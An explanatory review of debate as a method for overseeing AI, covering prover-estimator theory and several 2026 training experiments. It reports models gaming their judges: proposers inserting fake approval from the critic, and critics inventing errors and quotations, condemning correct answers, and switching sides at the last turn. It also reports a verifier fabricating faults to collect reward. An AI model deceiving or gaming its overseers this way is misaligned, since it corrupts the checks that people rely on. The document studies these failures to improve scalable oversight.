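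Human judgment has to be good enough to reliably reward correct answers to the questions the judge sees. During training, a model imitating human judges would usually do the judging, so it has to imitate them accurately as well. UK AISI excludes questions about values, partly because it expects people to be less biased about technical questions.

One reader of the 2025 post asked what would happen if people always rated negative-sounding claims as improbable. A critic could try to predict these ratings, but the ratings might contradict one another, and the proposer could exploit that. Irving agreed that systematic bias can undermine the method before the debate protocol matters. His example was people's optimism about new safety schemes, which is a particular problem here because the model in the safety case would be doing safety research.

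The sketch adds a check for research papers that leave the data centre. A version of the model debates each paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if the judge finds it sound every time. How much this helps depends on the chance that each debate catches an error. If that chance is 1 in 64, ten debates would catch a false paper only about 15% of the time. Repetition would not help if the judge made the same mistake in every debate. UK AISI concludes that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind.

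### Which real arguments are stable

An argument is more likely to be stable if it rests on several pieces of evidence and does not need all of them. Suppose a claim rests on three subclaims, each of these rests on three more, and so on for ten levels, which gives 59,049 simple claims at the bottom. If every claim needs all three of its supports, *ρ* is 3 at each level and 3¹⁰ is 59,049, so debate saves nothing over checking every simple claim. If any two of the three are enough, *ρ* is 1.5, and 1.5¹⁰ is about 58.

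A mathematical proof usually depends on every step, as does the halving method for checking a long computation, where both halves must be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using software to verify mathematical claims and keeping debate for questions that rest on uncertain evidence. They expect arguments in empirical science and law to be more stable. For computer code, they suggest the proposer supply enough tests that the case for the program would still hold if any one test were in doubt.

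More evidence doesn't make the rule for combining it correct. Two hundred sound studies may find that a drug works because journals rarely publish studies that find no effect. The critic could then check all 200 without finding a false subclaim, because the mistake is in the rule that a majority of published studies proves the drug works. In the October protocol, all parties accept this rule before the debate starts, and people have to check that it suits the question.

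Barnes does not think prover-estimator debate solves the physics examples that led her to the problem. She allows that the honest debaters in those experiments could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. But for some things a model knows, there may be no compact and stable argument. She gives the example of a model that has learned to translate without seeing any translations, which may know what a sentence means from patterns across a huge amount of text without being able to reduce them to a few claims that a person could check.

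### The first experiment with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, describe their experiment as the first to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They used questions about long passages and started with two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one as proposer and one as critic. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided whether the claims were true. They updated the critic after every batch of debates and the proposer after every fifth batch.

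The researchers trained the critic to be calibrated, which means that its claims rated 70% likely should be true about 70% of the time. They scored its estimates with the Brier score, the squared difference between the estimate and the truth. A critic that always answers 50% scores 0.25, and lower scores are better. The critic's score fluctuated throughout training without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The proposer hardly changed and usually earned a negative reward. Models with three and eight billion parameters showed no clear improvement either.

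In one transcript from the three-billion-parameter model, little of the protocol was working. The proposer's subclaims drifted from the claims they were meant to support, and the critic's estimates stayed near 50%, even though it could read the passage. A critic like this could not tell a subclaim that was 99% likely to be true from one that was certain, and obfuscated arguments depend on that kind of difference.

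Guan and Hou's experiment does not establish their claim that the failure is structural and not just a result of using small models. The debates were short, the models were far weaker than current ones, and training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. The critic also learned from direct labels on the subclaims, which would not be available for questions that people cannot answer. The results do show that a reward scheme with good theoretical properties may give models too weak a signal to learn from, which is a problem for the safety case's claim about training.

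The experiment did not test obfuscated arguments, and Guan and Hou recommend doing so only once the models can produce coherent subclaims and reasonable estimates. The October protocol does not need calibrated estimates, but Li and colleagues' work is purely theoretical. A proper test of either protocol would need long arguments with hidden flaws and honest arguments of similar length and structure. Irving has said that many earlier experiments on supervising strong models were too small to detect the problem. Barnes would prefer to run fewer debates, use well-trained judges, and ask whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably, not just whether they do better than a baseline.

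## Training critics and the problem of false objections

A critic argues the same kind of case thousands of times during training, which reinforces whatever sways the judge. In the usual scheme, the proposer's reward is *r*, the share of the judge's votes that go to its answer, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*. Neither reward depends on whether the critic's objection is true.

Suppose the answer is correct, the critic writes four different replies to it, and the judge votes eight times on each:

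| Critic's reply | Votes for the answer | Critic's reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the answer | 8 | 0 | −0.1875 |
| Complains about the problem's wording | 7 | 0.125 | −0.0625 |
| Points out a harmless skipped step | 6 | 0.25 | +0.0625 |
| Invents an arithmetic error | 5 | 0.375 | +0.1875 |

Many training algorithms sample several replies to the same solution and make the above-average ones more likely. Here, training would most encourage the invented error and most discourage honest confirmation, even though the answer received a majority of votes every time.

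When an answer is wrong, a critic can make up an error and, if the judge rejects the answer, receive the same reward as it would for finding the real error. The verdict is correct, so measuring the judge's accuracy would not reveal the problem.

The reward favours true objections over false ones only to the extent that the judge can tell them apart. The 2026 training experiments give mixed evidence on whether judges can do this well enough.

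### A critic that kept the judge reliable

The most favourable result comes from Kenton and colleagues, who trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems. The model started slightly worse than the judge but soon overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded the model directly for correct answers.

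On problems held back from training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that the peak is really higher with a critic than without one, but they note that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

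The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, but without one it fell while the model's reward kept rising. This matters because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy peaks, and so can't stop training then.

The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC),

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)),

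where *TP* and *TN* are the numbers of answers the judge rightly accepts and rightly rejects, and *FP* and *FN* are the numbers it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0. Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is 0.63. If the model then learns to get 20 of the wrong answers accepted, the MCC falls to 0.34, although the judge's accuracy only falls from 85% to 75%. In the experiment, MCC declined steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

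Without a critic, the proposer learned to include made-up remarks in its solutions, in which the judge or an opponent approved of its work. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. During training, the judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One problem is to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters left after lunch, given that the eighth of nine letters is already typed. The proposer assumed that the secretary would always type the ninth letter first, and got 128. The correct answer is 704, because the ninth letter could arrive at any point in the afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it before lunch. No critic took part, but the proposer wrote that the critic "can't find flaws" and predicted an "Easy win," and the judge accepted the solution.

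Slower learning may explain part of debate's advantage. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its usual value. They also used only half of each batch to train the proposer. The three runs without a critic differed only in their random seeds, so none of them shows how quickly the model would have exploited the judge at the lower rate.

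Some evidence suggests that the players were not simply learning slowly. The researchers matched proposers and critics from slightly different points in training. Later proposers did better against the same critic only until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same proposer only until about 25%. Both players seem to have stopped improving well before the end.

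### What the critics learned

By the end of training, critics with the Honest Broker instructions argued the same way as those with the Incentive-Aligned ones. One common objection pointed to a step the proposer had really skipped or a claim it had not justified, and the judge tended to find this convincing. Another was a quibble about the problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles rarely won a majority, but they sometimes won a vote or two, and each vote counts toward the critic's reward.

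In one successful debate, the problem was to minimise a product built from three ratios, *x*/*y*, *y*/*z* and *z*/*x*. The proposer worked out that the ratios must add up to at least about 3.62, and used that total to calculate a minimum of about 15.86. The critic objected that the ratios could never have this total, and the judge confirmed it. To reach that total under the conditions of the problem, each ratio would have to be about 1.21. Their product would then be about 1.76, but the product of these three ratios is always 1. The true minimum is about 15.97, so the flaw in the reasoning made the proposer's answer wrong.

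In another debate, the proposer correctly worked out when three logarithms form a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. It solved the general equation and separately checked the case where the first term is 0. The critic called this contradictory and claimed there might be other solutions. The judge went through the algebra, found none, and rejected the objection. In both debates, the critic announced a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase taken from its instructions, so its confident tone did not help distinguish the true objection from the false one.

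Kenton and colleagues weakened one judge by switching off its reasoning. This judge was easily swayed, and critics bluffed more boldly in front of it. They made up quotations, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and put their claims in bold or capital letters. Their valid objections mostly caught copying mistakes by the proposer.

Training corrected dishonesty in the proposer but not in the critic. In a further test with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers and the critic to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. The proposer came to ignore its instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win, and its peak accuracy was about the same as usual. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, which the judge continued to believe. This difference fits the reward rule, because being right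 usually helps a proposer, but when the answer is correct, a critic can gain only by misleading the judge.

Critics improved only slowly when they were rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. This may be partly because the judge rules on the final answer. Once the critic has shown that a step is wrong, the judge can no longer rely on the proposer's derivation and may have to solve the problem itself to find out whether the answer is wrong too.

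### Why critics needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. If the critic always wins, the proposer learns nothing, because right and wrong answers earn the same reward.

Kenton and colleagues responded with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. Training went similarly under all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. The researchers think training by debate will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

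Word limits also restrict honest critics. In the objection about the three ratios, the critic used about 70 words to state that the cubic equation for the ratios would have only one real solution instead of three, but did not prove this. The judge worked out the proof itself, at some length, and a weaker judge might have failed. Subtle errors take the most explaining and are also the ones a weak judge is most likely to miss. A limit restricts false objections less, because a critic can invent an error in one sentence that takes a page of working to disprove.

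### A judge that turned against correct answers

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a smaller experiment from the same year, in which critics did learn to exploit the judge. The smaller experiment used the harder questions from MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic. The judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or an untrained copy of the Qwen model. In the short version of the debate, the judge decided after the critic spoke once. In the long version, the proposer then gave a rebuttal and the critic spoke again before the decision.

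With the Llama judge, the proposer's accuracy rose more with a critic than without one, but less than when the reward was based on the correct answers. With the Qwen judge, all methods gave similar results because this judge could already classify nearly every answer correctly at the start of training.

But in the long debates with Llama, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The Qwen judge's accuracy fell in the same way, but more gradually. Transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, for instance by insisting that it was not a complete proof.

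In the long debates, the critic also learned to change sides. It first said the solution appeared correct, which gave the proposer nothing to rebut, and then called it incorrect in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. This is an extreme case of the last speaker's advantage.

The proposer could improve even while the judge was rejecting its correct answers, because correct answers earn more reward on average as long as the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the critic's attacks reduce these figures to 25% and 5%. The expected gain from being correct falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

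The researchers suggest that a developer who only wants good answers from the proposer might tolerate a dishonest critic. This seems risky, because a critic persuasive enough to get every answer rejected would leave the proposer with no training signal. If the critic can discredit one kind of correct answer more easily than others, the proposer will learn to avoid that kind. The proposer and critic are also the same model, so the model that gives the good answers has learned to make false accusations.

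The researchers report a single random seed for each method, and they spent more effort refining the debate prompts than the prompts for training without a critic. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to the task. They point out that MATH was nearly too easy for the Qwen model, and they think the researchers therefore weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or roughly 550 words. Critique length may also have mattered. Critics, too, could write up to 768 tokens in each speech, several times Google DeepMind's limit, and they spoke twice in the long debates.

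### Selecting arguments instead of training

Training changes the proposer and the critic together, so it is hard to tell which change caused a result. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, separated the two effects by using best-of-*N* selection instead of training. The model writes *N* replies and keeps the one the judge rates highest. A larger *N* puts more pressure on a player to win without changing the model.

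For each problem, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some debates, 20 rebuttals to each critique, or about 52,500 texts. The judge, the weaker Qwen3.6-35B, gave the probability that the solution was correct after reading each exchange. If a solution ranks *k*th from the bottom among the 50, the chance that it comes out as the best of *n* random draws is

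(*k*/50)*ⁿ* − ((*k* − 1)/50)*ⁿ*.

The first term is the chance that no draw beats it, and the second is the chance that every draw is worse. The judge's five favourite solutions have a combined 10% chance of being selected with one draw and a 65% chance with ten. Selection for the critic works in reverse, favouring the critiques that do the most damage. The researchers first calculated how each solution fared against the critic's selection, then selected among the solutions.

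The experiment used 28 problems that Sonnet usually failed. They included programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check a proof. Without a critic, selecting the programs that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, but on the puzzles selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

Adding a critic generally improved the proposer's accuracy, and it reduced judge hacking on programs and proofs. Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques made no further measurable difference on any task. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programs and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs, even though the judge rated the selected proofs more highly. The proposer was not allowed to concede, so it may have been defending faulty proofs that the judge, which could not run Lean, had no way to check.

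The researchers also gave the proposer extra room to think, to match the length of the debate. The debates still did better on programs and puzzles, but not on Lean proofs. The overall pattern was similar on a random sample of 30 problems.

Arcadia Alignment considers the result about selecting critiques inconclusive. Under heavy selection, the estimates depend on a few of the sampled texts, so they become noisier where an effect should be largest. Selection helped on half of the ten programming problems, because the more damaging critiques more often contained a successful numerical counterexample. On another problem, even the more damaging critiques contained no such counterexample, and selection made the results worse.

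One of the successful cases is less clear than it first appears. A random walk starts at the centre of a tree with several arms of equal length and ends when it has visited every node. The program must calculate the expected number of moves. For two arms of length 1, the proposer's formula gives 6. In a weak critique, the critic also got 6 and concluded that the formula matched. In a more damaging critique, the critic got 4 and called this a definitive counterexample, and the judge's estimated probability that the program was correct dropped to zero.

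The right number is 5. The first move reaches the end of one arm. Each attempt to reach the other end takes two moves, back to the centre and out again, and succeeds half the time, so getting there takes four more moves on average. The critic had found an input on which the program fails, but the critic's own calculation was also wrong. A reward based on the judge's verdict would be the same for this critique as for a correct one.

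### Whether the critic has to learn

Kenton and colleagues also tried critics that did not learn during training. In preliminary experiments, these did no better than having no critic, or did worse, and the researchers conclude that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. This seems to contradict Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary critic helps and that optimising it adds nothing measurable. Kenton and colleagues give their finding in one sentence without figures, and the same sentence covers their experiments with draws, so it is weak evidence. The two studies also differed in many ways:

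| | Arcadia Alignment | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Claude Sonnet 4.6 without private reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Flash class with private reasoning |
| Fixed critic | Same model as the proposer | Unnamed models accessed through an API |
| Judge | Qwen3.6-35B, one-word verdict | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, written reasoning |
| Task | Programs, puzzles and Lean proofs | Competition mathematics |
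| Optimisation | Selection among 50 solutions per problem | Many training steps across problems |
| Critiques behind each solution's score | 50, combined | One, in the main experiment |

The last two differences seem the most likely to matter. When Arcadia Alignment did not optimise the critic, a solution's score was its average over 50 critiques, so one bad critique hardly affected it. A follow-up analysis posted with the study found that this averaging had a large effect. Selecting the most damaging of the same critiques had little effect, except in programming debates with a rebuttal. A proposer in training usually faces one critique at a time, so a poor critique can lead to a reward for a wrong answer or a penalty for a right one.

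Selection also cannot show what a proposer would learn over many problems, because it only chooses among replies the model already gives, while training can make a rare trick common. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems while mathematical skills are more specific, so learning to exploit the judge would carry over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics. A proposer could learn a fixed critic's weaknesses in the same way, but a critic that was also learning could adapt.

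If so, both findings could be right, because a fixed critic would help under the mild pressure of selection but lose its value during a long training run. Arcadia Alignment raises a similar possibility, that optimising the critic may start to help only once the proposer has learned to beat the ordinary one. To test this, researchers could train the same proposer once against a fixed critic and once against a learning critic, with the same judge and problems. They could also vary how many critiques each solution receives.

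### Giving the proposer a reply

Rebuttals are the possible remedy for false objections with the most evidence from training. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, rebuttals helped only with the weakened judge, whose verdicts became unreliable soonest when there was no critic. With that judge and a rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

In one of these debates, the critic could not name an error and asked the judge to look closely at the proposer's use of calculus. The proposer replied, accurately, that its derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the answer. Proposers also learned to use bold text, capital letters and accusations against the critic in their rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues were encouraged by the better verdicts and the solutions, but not by how the debaters had learned to argue.

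A rebuttal is of little use if the critic can wait until after it to object, as the critic did in the MATH experiment. The proposer gets the same advantage if it speaks last instead, and the Lean results suggest that this can help wrong answers win.

The write-up of the MATH experiment proposes simultaneous closing statements, in which neither debater sees the other's final speech before writing its own. This had not yet been tested in training. It would stop the critic from tailoring its last speech to the proposer's, but the critic could still make a new accusation that nobody can answer, so the judge would probably also have to ignore any objection that first appears in a closing statement.

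### Penalties and checks for false objections

The same researchers propose penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that an objection is false. Suppose a false objection raises the critic's expected reward by 0.2. If the judge recognises half of the false objections, the penalty must be more than 0.4 to make them unprofitable. But if the judge also mistakes a tenth of the true objections for false ones, a penalty of 1 lowers an honest critic's reward by an average of 0.1 each time it objects. A critic with good but incomplete evidence of an error may then do better by staying silent. The proposer also has a reason to call every objection false, and the judge has to decide who is right.

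Another option is to have a separate model check the flaws the critic reports. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested this outside debate. The researchers trained a verifier to list the faults in a mathematical proof and give the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward was one minus the difference between its score and an expert's. The researchers saw that a verifier could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults.

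They therefore trained a second model, called a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. It learned from experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a report with the right score but a rating of 0.5 received half the full reward.

The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before. But the ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. The increase could mean that the reported faults were more often real, or that the verifier had become better at writing reports that the meta-verifier rated highly. More encouragingly, Shao and colleagues later used repeated checks of this kind to label new proofs without human help, and they report that the labels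 agreed well with experts' judgments. They consider it easier to check a reported fault than to find one.

In the earlier example of a correct answer, the critic earned 0.1 on average for confirming it and 0.3 for objecting. If a false objection earns nothing when the checker catches it, the checker must catch more than two thirds of false objections for honesty to earn the critic more. If the judge is more gullible and accepts the answer only 30% of the time after a false objection, the checker would have to catch more than 86%.

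The checker would therefore have to be most reliable where the judge is least reliable. It would also need its own training, and expert ratings like those of Shao and colleagues may not be available for the questions that debate is meant for. A checker built from a model much like the judge would probably miss many of the false objections that fool the judge, and critics would learn to make those during training. Ordinary software would not have this weakness when checking quotations, and it could have caught the ones that critics made up for the weakened judge, but it could not tell whether a skipped step was harmless or fatal.
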